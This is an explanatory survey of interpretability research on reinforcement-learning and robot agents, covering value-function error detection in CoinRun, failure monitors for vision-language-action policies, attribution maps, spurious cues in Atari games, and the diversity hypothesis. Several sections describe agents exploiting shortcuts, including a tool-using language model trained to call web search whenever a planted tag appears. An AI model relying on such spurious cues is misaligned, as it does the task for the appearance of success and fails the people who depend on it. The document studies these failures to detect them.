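Schulman and colleagues point out that setting $\lambda$ below 1 biases the estimate only when the value function is inaccurate. This bias is a drawback in training, but it does no harm when the goal is to find errors in the value function. With $\lambda = 1$, the spike would still lower the estimate by 0.03, but every estimate would also include the effects of chance events throughout the rest of the level.

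GAE misses errors that do not change the value output suddenly. If the value output is slightly too high throughout a level that the agent completes, no step stands out. StateMask, an earlier method that *RICE* (2024) builds on, searches for important steps without using the agent's value function. It trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones at some steps while keeping the final reward as close to normal as possible. The steps it leaves alone are those where the agent's choice matters. These can include a routine jump over lava, which GAE would not flag if the jump goes as expected. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends StateMask to several agents acting together.

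### A false coin and a false buzzsaw

The team found two brief false detections through the GAE search. In one, the value output rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to appear next to a wall, and the network detected it as a coin.

In the other, the value output fell from 94% to 85% for one frame. The character was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, and the network misidentified it as a buzzsaw. A real buzzsaw was also in view, but most of the negative credit went to the character. By the same arithmetic as before, this dip raises the advantage estimate by 0.09 on that frame, so the agent's action looks unusually good.

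Neither error changed the agent's behaviour. A false buzzsaw could have changed the action probabilities too, because the policy and the value function share their hidden layers. The team thinks the errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

The false buzzsaw explanation is the less certain of the two because the credits on that frame were hard to interpret. The character also comes in beige and green, so one could test the explanation directly by repainting the character in one of those colors, leaving the rest of the frame unchanged, and checking whether the value output recovers.

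### What a systematic study would need

These cases show that such errors occur and that an analyst using the viewer can find plausible causes for them. But the team picked the cases by hand, so we can't tell from them how common each cause is or how many failures nobody could explain. They also lack a comparison with successes. If enemies often pass in front of buzzsaws in levels that the agent completes, a hidden buzzsaw is only part of the explanation.

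A systematic study would start with every failure in a large random batch of levels. The team tested the agent on 10,000 levels, and it failed 73, or about 1 in 140. Buzzsaws caused 37 of these failures, enemies caused 28, and the remaining 8 had other or multiple causes. At that rate, collecting 100 buzzsaw deaths would take about 27,000 levels. Several people would then assign each failure a cause from a list fixed in advance, without seeing one another's answers, and would do the same for similar moments in successful levels.

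*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that ordinary testing finds rare, catastrophic failures very inefficiently, and recommends using adversarial tests to search for them. This would give researchers more failures to study, but would not show how often each kind occurs in normal play.

The study would also have to rerun the failed levels. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) does this for language-model agents by resuming a run from successive steps and measuring how often the agent succeeds from each. A sharp drop in the success rate between two steps shows where the agent lost the task, even if a reader of the log would place the failure elsewhere.

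The same procedure would work in CoinRun. If the agent completed 95 of 100 reruns that started just before it pressed "down", but only 20 of 100 that started just after, the button press would account for most of the failure. The policy's action probabilities would show whether pressing "down" was likely or an unlucky draw. To test the hidden-buzzsaw explanation, an experimenter could draw the buzzsaw in front of the enemy and rerun the level from there.

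### Predicting the failures of robot policies

Recent research on predicting failures from internal features mostly concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes them as combining pretrained image and language representations with large robot datasets. Two of the best known, OpenVLA and π0.5, learned by imitating recorded movements, not by collecting reward. Such a policy has no value function, so researchers can't use generalized advantage estimation (GAE) and have to build a separate failure monitor.

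*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) studies a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks such as putting two moka pots on a stove. The robot attempted each task from 50 starting states and succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 runs. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the policy's activations and fitted simple classifiers that predict the outcome from each feature's average activity over the last 40 steps.

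The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the 95 held-out test runs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers that used the raw activations did about as well, at 0.80.

Part of this accuracy may come from recognising the task. Success rates ranged from 12% for the task with two moka pots to 80% for placing a book in a caddy. Rogers and colleagues compared their classifiers only with a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome. Based on their published success rates, a predictor that knew only the task would score about 0.70 over the 500 runs, compared with the classifiers' 0.68 in the first 80 steps.

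Rogers and colleagues also checked whether the warnings came early enough to be useful. They restored saved states from the failed runs and let the policy continue four times from each. The point of no return is the moment after which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%. With four attempts per state, this means that none succeeded. On frames before this point, the AUROC was 0.71 for the sparse features and 0.65 for the raw activations, with overlapping confidence intervals. The table shows how the alarm performed at three thresholds.

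| Failure probability that triggers the alarm | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

Four continuations give only a rough estimate. If one of the four succeeds, the true chance of success could be from about 5% to 70%.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* tests a method called MIND on the policies OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA 2.0. The paper does not describe how LingBot-VLA was trained, but the policy generates movements by gradual denoising, as π0.5 does, which suggests it was trained by imitation. MIND gives a sparse feature a name from a fixed list, such as "gripper closing next", and keeps the name only if it is correct at least 90% of the time when the feature is active in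 new episodes. MIND's monitor records whether each named feature is on, how much it has been on recently, and how often it has switched. The comparison monitor uses the full activations.

| Policy and tasks | Recorded attempts | AUROC, full activations | AUROC, named features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Spatial | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Object | 200 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 200 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
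| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 200 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 200 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 478 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 19 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 22 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The two monitors are about equally accurate. On the simulated π0.5 tasks, the named features cut the false alarm rate from 6% to 3%, a difference of only two or three of the 88 successful test runs. The LingBot-VLA monitors were given only the opening frames, because failed runs last longer and their length would have revealed the outcome. Most of the failures with the pot happened after those frames. On the real robot, the results are consistent with chance.

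MIND did clearly beat a rule that raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. On the simulated π0.5 tasks, this rule fired a median of 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 for MIND. Other simple detectors are stronger competition:

- *SAFE* (2025) predicts a single failure score from a policy's ordinary activations and also works on tasks it was not trained on.
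- *ActProbe* (2026) ignores the activations and uses only two numbers, the size of the planned movements and how much the plan changes from one step to the next. On π0.5 in the RoboCasa simulator, it caught most of the failures that *SAFE* caught, as well as some that *SAFE* missed.
- *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) estimates from the activations how far the robot has got with its task, and compares this with successful demonstrations. Like *VLA-FAIL*, which looks for unusual activations and inconsistent plans, it needs no failed runs for training.

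Sparse features are therefore not necessary for detecting failures. The main reason to use them is that they might explain one.

### Do the sparse features explain the failures?

Rogers and colleagues looked for features whose strongest activity coincided with failure. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed. These runs came from four tasks, and the feature was typically active when the robot was almost motionless near the object it was supposed to pick up. Three other features also had 29 failures in their top 30 runs, but each one's top runs all came from a single task. For at least two of them, this was the moka pot task, where 88% of runs fail anyway, so about 26 failures out of 30 would be expected by chance.

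A vision-language model described the selected features, and a second test measured how well the descriptions predicted when the features would be active in new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions of other features. Rogers and colleagues did not alter any features, and they call the features markers of success or failure, not causes.

MIND explains an alarm by splitting the monitor's score. If $z_j$ is one of the recorded numbers, $w_j$ is its weight, and bars mark averages over successful frames, then

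$$s - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j (z_j - \bar{z}_j)$$

The terms add up exactly, as in integrated gradients, but they break down the monitor's score, not the robot's action. A feature can contribute a lot to that score just because it tends to accompany failure. The exact split also requires a linear monitor, but the monitor for the simulated π0.5 tasks used decision trees.

In one OpenVLA run, the robot was supposed to pick up a black bowl, and the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. MIND's diagnosis was that the policy had decided to close the gripper too early. That decision accounted for 30% of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl had ever been active. But the largest contribution, 32%, came from the inactivity of features that are active on every ordinary frame, which does little to explain what went wrong.

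The MIND experiments did include interventions. For 12 of 14 concepts, holding a single feature at a high value made OpenVLA's arm move in the named direction on at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% normally. Random directions had almost no effect. On π0.5, the same intervention moved the arm along the right axis but in the opposite direction. These tests show that the features can control movement, but they do not confirm the explanations of failures. All 14 OpenVLA concepts were arm movements, so the tests did not cover the gripper decision in the bowl example. No experiment tested whether correcting a suspect feature would have made a failed run succeed.

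The diagnoses were often wrong about the type of failure. A language model turned the feature record into a short note, and the category in the note matched the simulator's for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A mechanical rule applied to the same record matched 16. The notes described the record fairly accurately, so the main problem is that the named features do not distinguish the failure types well enough.

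*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu, 2026) uses a probe to predict the type of failure from ordinary activations. The paper also releases a dataset of 3,180 annotated episodes. A prediction counts as correct if the true type is among the top three guesses. On unseen tasks, the probe improved this accuracy by up to 44% over a baseline that guesses the most common types. Predicting the failure type could help a robot choose a corrective action, but it does not identify which feature in the policy caused the failure.

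## Can attribution catch an agent that relies on the wrong cue?

An agent can score well in training by relying on a spurious correlation, in which a cue accompanies reward throughout training but isn't part of the task. Such an agent may have no failures to replay until the correlation breaks. Attribution might reveal the problem earlier, because it can be applied to good actions as easily as to bad ones.

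### A planted cue

Greydanus and colleagues tested this by planting a cue. They added "hint pixels" to the top of every Atari frame, one for each action, and lit up the pixel for the action that a strong expert agent considered best. They then trained agents to predict the expert's actions from these frames. Control agents got the same training, but with random hint pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself. (Both groups learned by imitation, not from reward.)

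After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the experimenters could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. Blur maps showed a clear difference in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout.

Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video alone | Video with maps |
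|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent trained with real hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

From the video alone, 67.7% of the students said that the flawed agent used the ball. With the maps, the same percentage (21 students) correctly said that it mainly used the hint pixels. Only 18 judged the control agent more robust, so at least three students identified the cue but did not conclude that the flawed agent was fragile. Everyone watched the plain videos first, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the clips twice.

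This cue was easy to spot because nothing in the game happens where the hint pixels are. An agent that plays properly has no reason to respond to them, so any brightness there is suspicious.

Greydanus and colleagues also looked for cues they had not planted, in games their agents played badly. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track the corridors that the player had cleared of dots rather than the player or the ghosts. A cleared corridor shows where the player has been, so the agents could have used it in place of the player's position. In the racing game Enduro, the map highlighted distant mountains instead of a car that the agent should have avoided. Both readings are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by refilling a corridor or moving the mountains.

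### The opponent in Pong

In Pong, the built-in opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded positions every ten frames, and found a Pearson correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore position its own paddle to return the ball by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

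Delfosse and colleagues discovered this without a saliency map, using agents they had built called SCoBots, whose decisions a person can read. A SCoBot receives a list of objects, computes relations between them, such as vertical distances, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In one Pong frame, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball, which led the researchers to examine how the opponent moves.

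They then tested ordinary deep agents, which learn from pixels. These agents won the normal game by 16.4 points on average, while a random agent lost by 20.7. When the experimenters made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the deep agents' scores fell to about the random level. Yet saliency maps of such agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope.

### Why the map looked right

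An agent that watches the ball can also use the opponent's position, because it scores by hitting the ball where the opponent can't reach it. A bright opponent on the map is therefore not a warning sign, unlike bright hint pixels. The map shows that the output responds to the opponent, but not how the network uses the opponent's position.

To see how two very different agents can produce similar maps, suppose an agent estimates the ball's height as

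$$\hat{y} = w\,y_{\text{opponent}} + (1-w)\,y_{\text{ball}}$$

and moves its own paddle to that height. For any $w$ strictly between 0 and 1, the agent's action depends on the ball and both paddles, so all three can show up on the map. The paddle is 16 pixels high, so an error of up to 8 pixels still returns the ball. The table compares an agent that mostly watches the ball with one that mostly watches the opponent.

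| Situation | Estimate with $w = 0.1$ | Estimate with $w = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ball at 120, opponent at 118 | 119.8 (returns the ball) | 118.2 (returns the ball) |
| Ball at 120, opponent stopped at 60 | 114 (returns the ball) | 66 (misses the ball) |

In normal play, the two agents behave almost identically. Once the opponent stops following the ball, the second agent misses by a wide margin.

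In this simple model, the gradients would distinguish the agents, since the estimate changes by $w$ for each pixel the opponent moves and by $1-w$ for each pixel the ball moves. But a real attribution map scores individual pixels, so an object's brightness in the map also depends on its size, its contrast and the attribution method. For example, blurring nearly erases a tiny ball but leaves a paddle visible at its original height.

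The map also can't show which property of an object the agent uses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) explains that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's vertical position. The ball could still be bright on the map because the agent uses its horizontal position to predict when it will arrive.

### Why the intervention worked

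In the invisible-opponent test, the agents might have played badly just because they had never seen a Pong screen with only one paddle. A second test avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball. As Blüml and colleagues describe it, a program keeps overwriting the opponent's height in the game's memory with its previous value while the ball is moving towards the agent. Each frame still shows a complete game of Pong, but the opponent's height no longer indicates the ball's. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance drops in this version too.

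The change does not make the game harder for a player who watches the ball. Blüml and colleagues consider this essential, because a lower score in a harder game might only reflect the added difficulty. A SCoBot trained without the opponent in its list of objects plays the version with an invisible opponent successfully, so that version is also winnable.

Blüml and colleagues extended this kind of test to 17 Atari games and about 30 variations, most of them simplifications. They used a tool that *HackAtari* (2024) introduced with 50 variations. Every type of agent they tested lost a substantial part of its score, although one type, IMPALA, stayed above human level on average. They also recruited 128 people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. People adapted far better than the agents did.

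Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but a lower score on a modified game does not show that an agent relies on a shortcut, let alone which one. In one variation of Freeway, a game about crossing a road, all the cars stand still. Crossing is then trivial for a person, but the agent may fail because it has never seen a road full of stationary cars. The evidence from Pong is stronger because the experimenters suspected a specific cue and changed only that cue.

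They also claim that altering the environment is the only way to demonstrate such a shortcut explicitly in a deep agent. That may be true, but the experimenters first suspected the shortcut because of a SCoBot's decision tree, and without it they might not have thought to stop the opponent.

Dillies and colleagues encountered the same correlation when they wrote a program to infer a game's rules from recorded play and the contents of the game's memory. From about 8,000 steps of Pong played by a person, the program produced the rule that the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed. The opponent actually moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it, but the program's simpler rule fits almost all of the recorded steps. One solution they propose is to let the program change the ball's speed and see whether the opponent's movement changes directly.

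They also point out that describing the game as a list of objects does not break the correlation, because the list includes both the ball and the opponent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) nevertheless reports that masking everything except the objects can reduce the agent's reliance on the opponent.

### Attention profiles

A viewer can see that three objects in the Pong map are bright, but not how their relevance compares with that for another agent, or for the same agent earlier in training. Beylier and colleagues therefore add up the relevance within each object. They call an object's share the agent's "attention" to it, a term unrelated to the attention layers in a language model.

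They first use layer-wise relevance propagation to find how much each unit $k$ in the last hidden layer contributes to the output, and keep the smallest set $S$ of units that accounts for at least 90% of the total. They then trace each of these units back to the pixels separately. The attention to object $o$ is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\sum_{p \in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

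where $X$ is a set of 50 observations, $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of unit $k$ for the output, $P_o$ is the set of pixels that belong to the object, and $R_p^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ for unit $k$.

Suppose three hidden units account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the output on one frame. The method drops the third. If the first unit gets 70% of its relevance from the bricks and the second gets 20%, the attention to the bricks is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48$.

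Beylier and colleagues measure every agent on the same 50 observations throughout training, so any change in an agent's profile must come from a change in the network's weights. They pair the profiles with tests of the agents' behaviour.

#### Breakout

They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. A2C and PPO are actor-critic methods that learn from recent play. DQN and QR-DQN learn action values and repeatedly reuse past experience stored in a replay buffer.

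Early in training, all four kinds of agent shifted attention from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle, before their performance improved noticeably. Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents shifted attention back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. Performance does not explain this difference, because QR-DQN scored about 400 points, like A2C and PPO, while DQN scored about 200.

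The experimenters then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all of their score, but A2C and PPO agents were barely affected. As a control, the experimenters recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks. This had no measurable effect on any agent, so the DQN and QR-DQN agents were not just reacting to any change of colour.

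The profile correctly indicated which agents would be vulnerable, but it did not show that colour was the problem. An agent that aims at bricks has good reason to respond to them. Only the recolouring showed that the DQN and QR-DQN agents depended on what the bricks looked like.

Beylier and colleagues suspected that the replay buffer was responsible, because it lets an agent learn repeatedly from a few rare arrangements of bricks. They retrained DQN and QR-DQN with buffers of 100 to 1,000,000 steps. Attention to the bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the buffer is probably not the whole explanation.

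The final profiles also differed between algorithms in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Separation between algorithms ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the four games, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Beylier and colleagues tried three alternative attribution methods, and all three showed the DQN and QR-DQN agents' preference for bricks. One of them, SmoothGrad, also gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did.

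#### Pong with two balls

Beylier and colleagues next built their own Pong and trained 50 A2C agents on each of three versions. The first had a single ball. The second added another ball that brought no reward. In the third, the agent gained a point each time it hit the extra ball and lost one each time it missed.

When the extra ball brought no reward, agents still paid some attention to it, but less than to the original ball. When it did, they paid more attention to the extra ball than to the original. The experimenters then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball they had paid more attention to, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference.

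Agents from the version with the unrewarded ball sometimes went for that ball too. Beylier and colleagues describe this as misallocated attention. The unrewarded ball may have begun as a useful cue. Both balls start from the middle with the same horizontal direction and opposite vertical directions, so an agent could infer the height of one from the height of the other until a paddle touches one of them. Starting the balls in unrelated directions would test this explanation.

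The agents that preferred the rewarded extra ball, by contrast, did what the reward encouraged, even if the designer wanted them to concentrate on beating the opponent. The profile can reveal such a preference, but someone still has to decide whether the agent learned a false cue or the reward was badly chosen.

This game offers the same shortcut as Atari Pong, because the opponent always moves to the height of the original ball. The profiles include attention to the opponent's paddle, but the behavioural test covered only the balls, so it cannot show whether the agents used the opponent to locate the original ball.

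#### Moving buttons

The third experiment used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. A screen shows a colour, and the agent has four seconds to press the button of that colour. The agent receives images and proprioceptive signals.

Agents paid more attention to proprioception than to vision. The buttons never moved, so an agent could read the colour from the screen and reach for a memorised position without looking at the buttons. Beylier and colleagues trained another group with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. After 50 million steps, these agents paid significantly more attention to the buttons ($p = 0.009$, ten agents per group), but their average score was −4.5, compared with 76.4 for agents trained with fixed buttons. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically conclusive.

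Greater attention to the right object therefore did not mean better performance. The moving-button task is harder, and these agents had not mastered it. The comparison supports the idea that agents can rely on memorised positions when the buttons are fixed, but it does not measure how much the original agents did so. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones and see where the arm goes.

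#### The objects have to be chosen in advance

Like object masking, a profile covers only objects that someone has defined. In the Atari games, Beylier and colleagues took the positions of moving objects from the game's memory and marked fixed objects by hand. If nobody had listed the hint pixels in the earlier experiment, their relevance would not have appeared under any object. A simple precaution is to report the background as a separate entry. That entry would often be large, since in the custom Pong games the three alternative attribution methods put more than 60% of the relevance on the background.

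Relations between objects are harder to include. The SCoBot's decision in Pong depended on the distance between the paddles, which no set of pixels represents. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their method may obscure features such as distances and velocities.

An object's size also affects its share of attention. Doubling the ball's size greatly increased the attention it received, even before training began. Comparing the same object across agents is therefore safer than comparing a ball with a paddle in a single profile.

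### A language model that chooses the wrong tool

Agents based on language models can also learn to rely on false cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 maths problems, for which code helps. The agent received a reward only for a correct final answer.

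In each training run, the experimenters added one irrelevant cue to the factual questions, such as a tag that looked like the label of a web index. They then gave the trained agent maths problems with and without the cue and measured

$$\Delta = \pi(\text{search} \mid \text{problem with cue}) - \pi(\text{search} \mid \text{problem alone})$$

where $\pi$ is the observed rate of search calls. The problem is the same in both conditions, so a large difference means that the cue is prompting the search. The table shows the results on two sets of problems, school-level maths (GSM8K) and harder maths (DeepMath).

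| Cue | School maths, with / without cue | Harder maths, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 40.1% / 0.9% | 22.6% / 2.7% |
| Reference tag | 21.3% / 1.2% | 9.5% / 1.8% |
| Instruction on how to format the answer | 9.5% / 0.0% | 23.4% / 1.7% |

For agents trained without a cue, the difference was never more than 1.8 percentage points. Someone checking only the answers could easily have missed the problem. On school maths, accuracy was 83.0% with the web-index tag and 84.4% without it, because the agent can make a useless search and still get the right answer. The formatting instruction did more harm, as accuracy was 81.6% with it and 93.4% without it.

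Cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, had no comparable effect. When the experimenters added them to the maths problems in training, the agent later made about as many unnecessary Python calls on factual questions as an agent trained without them. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent never got better at the maths. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. They suggest that an agent associates a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well.

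The cue's meaning also mattered. The agent learned the programming cues added to the factual questions, but its search rate on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points.

With the formatting instruction, the shortcut appeared when at least 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual questions, and largely disappeared at 70%. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

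Yang and colleagues did not use an attribution method. The paired problems exposed the shortcut, and the researchers knew which words to remove because they had planted them. With ordinary training data, nobody has a list of such words. Attributing the choice of tool to words in the prompt might produce one, but this experiment does not show whether attribution would have identified the planted tags.

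They also found a remedy that does not require knowing the cue. Another language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost reward for unnecessary calls. This reduced the difference in search rates to 0.3 points or less.

### How to test a suspected cue

Attribution is most useful here as a source of suspects. Changing one suspect at a time can then show whether the agent depends on it. In Pong, the procedure would go as follows:

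1. **List the candidates.** Add up the attribution for each object and for the background, and compare the totals with those of other agents or earlier stages of training. Include objects that have an innocent explanation, such as the opponent.
2. **Make a prediction.** If the agent uses the opponent to locate the ball, then moving the opponent up while the ball stays where it is should make the agent move up.
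3. **Change the suspected cue alone.** Edit the game state, not the pixels, and keep the frame as ordinary as possible. The change should not make the task harder for an agent that uses the right cue. Make a similar change to something irrelevant as a control, as Beylier and colleagues did with the wall and score display.
4. **Change the intended cue alone.** Move the ball and leave the opponent where it is.

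The agent's responses to the last two changes can then be read together.

| Moving the opponent changes the action | Moving the ball changes the action | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The agent relies on the opponent |
| No | Yes | The agent relies on the ball |
| Yes | Yes | The agent uses both, perhaps for different purposes |
| No | No | The agent uses another cue, or the changes were too small |

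The same approach works in CoinRun, where the coin is always at the end of the level during training and an experimenter can move it elsewhere. An experimenter who can only remove a cue should remove it both on its own and together with any other cue that carries the same information.

The experimenter should also let the game continue to see whether the change in action affects the score. A drop would confirm that the agent needs the cue, but it might not show how the agent uses it, as with the displayed score in Amidar.

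This procedure can only test cues that somebody has proposed. An attribution method may miss an important cue, and a person reading the map may dismiss a highlighted one as harmless. So it is still worth testing agents on many simple variations of a game, chosen without a particular cue in mind. If the score drops on one of them, attribution can help narrow down the cause.

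## Does training on more varied levels make an agent easier to interpret?

Changing a game after training can expose an agent that relies on the wrong cue. Variation between levels may also matter during training, because it affects which features the network develops. The CoinRun team reported that training on many randomised levels was essential for finding any interpretable features, and proposed that this holds more generally.

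### The diversity hypothesis

The team found layer 2b, which detects objects, the easiest to interpret. CoinRun's generator rearranges platforms, enemies and buzzsaws in every level, but it draws them from a small stock of pictures, and the rules of the game never change. So the most interpretable features detected the objects whose arrangement varied across the training levels.

The diversity hypothesis generalises this. It holds that a network will usually develop interpretable features at some level of abstraction if its training data are diverse enough at that level, and only if they are. The team did not formally define "level of abstraction", but their examples are visual patterns, objects and game dynamics.

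The "only if" half of the hypothesis rests on the idea that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general, such as one that responds to buzzsaws wherever they are. An agent that trains on a few levels doesn't need to learn such a feature, because it can do just as well by recognising a particular patch of background and memorising what comes next.

The team does not expect the "if" half to hold strictly, because features must also be relevant to the task. Varying something that never affects the reward need not produce a feature for it. They still expect this half to hold very often in practice, because they think a lack of diversity is usually what prevents an agent from generalising.

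### From 100 levels to 100,000

To test the hypothesis, the team trained agents on fixed sets of levels, using seven set sizes and two agents per size. They extracted eight features from each agent by factorising the credits for the value output. Two researchers then scored the features independently, without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently focused on the same objects and its credit made sense, which ruled out credit for background objects. The team also tested each agent on 10,000 levels outside its training set.

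| Training levels | Unseen levels completed, two agents | Features judged interpretable, range of four ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62–64% | 4–53% | 20% |
| 300 | 67–68% | 6–23% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 73–75% | 10–21% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 24–45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97–98% | 54–90% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 75–90% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 70–96% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so nobody could have seen the difference from training performance.

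The value output of an agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly as the character moved through a level. The team took this as a sign that the agent had memorised the number of steps left. When an agent is certain to reach the coin, the correct value does rise smoothly as the coin gets closer, because future rewards are discounted. An agent that has memorised a level can produce this curve by recognising the scenery, and this agent's features did focus on irrelevant background objects.

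### How much does the experiment show?

The team called these results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven, and listed several flaws. The scoring was subjective and noisy. The researchers were only partly blind to how many levels an agent had trained on, since a smooth value curve reveals that the number was small. They also stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, because the work was tedious, and stopping at that point can make a trend look stronger than it is.

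The ratings were quite noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Without the higher score, the average for 100 levels would be 9% instead of 20%, and the apparent dip between 100 and 300 levels would disappear. Still, the lowest rating at 30,000 or 100,000 levels was 70%, and the highest at 300 to 3,000 levels was 45%. Ordinary disagreement between two people is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, although imperfect blinding might explain some of it.

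Another problem is that the interpretability score partly measures whether the agent plays for sensible reasons. Suppose a feature responds reliably to one green hill in the background, and the agent uses the hill to tell how far it has got. A person could understand this feature, but it would score lower because background objects "should not" matter. This makes some correlation between the score and performance on unseen levels almost inevitable. Separate scores for how consistently a feature responds and how sensible it is to use would have shown how much of the trend remains for consistency alone.

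Interpretability also did not rise in step with generalisation. Completion of unseen levels rose by 11 percentage points between 100 and 1,000 training levels, while interpretability ratings stayed low. Completion rose by only 7 points between 3,000 and 10,000 levels, but the average rating almost doubled. This could reflect a threshold in diversity, as the phrase "diverse enough" implies, but two agents per training-set size are too few to locate one.

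Since the team varied only the number of levels, the experiment cannot show whether diversity makes features interpretable *by* making agents generalise. To test this, one could train several agents on the same 1,000 levels and make some of them generalise better with standard regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. If those agents' features were also easier to interpret, generalisation would be the more likely cause. The team also raised the possibility that large enough networks might develop interpretable features without diverse training, because very large networks sometimes generalise better than medium-sized ones.

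### Why generated images stayed blank

The team could read their main agent's features from real frames, but another common technique, gradient-based feature visualisation, failed on the same agent, even though the agent trained on a practically unlimited supply of levels. The technique starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation of a chosen channel. For a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the result often contains recognisable textures or parts of objects. For CoinRun, only the first layer gave comparable pictures, while later layers gave the featureless clouds of colour mentioned earlier.

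The team tried a long list of remedies:

- They shifted the image by random amounts between steps, with both larger and smaller shifts than usual, so that the result could not depend on exact pixel positions.
- They penalised extreme colours. This shrank the brightly coloured area but did not help otherwise.
- They changed the target, for example by maximising a direction from the factorisation instead of a single channel.
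- They retrained the agent with procedurally generated pictures of the game's objects, added noise to the frames, and briefly tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs designed to mislead it.

None of these noticeably improved the pictures. The team thinks this is because CoinRun does not demand much visual ability. An agent can recognise a coin from a small arrangement of pixels, say yellow beside brown, because hardly anything else in the game looks like that. This shortcut works on real frames, but an optimiser searching through all possible images can trigger it with patterns that look nothing like a coin. The false coin described earlier, a yellow-brown shape next to a wall, fits this explanation.

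The failure complicates the hypothesis in two ways. First, under the hypothesis, a lack of visual variety should harm only features at the level of visual patterns, but here it seems to have prevented the technique from working on object features too, perhaps because the gradient has to pass through the earlier layers to reach the pixels. Second, nothing improved when the team added visual variety. They suggested that diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task requires, since an agent can ignore variation it does not need to understand.

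This refinement is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If varied training fails to produce interpretable features, one can always reply that it was the wrong kind of variation. To avoid this, a researcher would have to specify in advance which variation a task requires the agent to handle.

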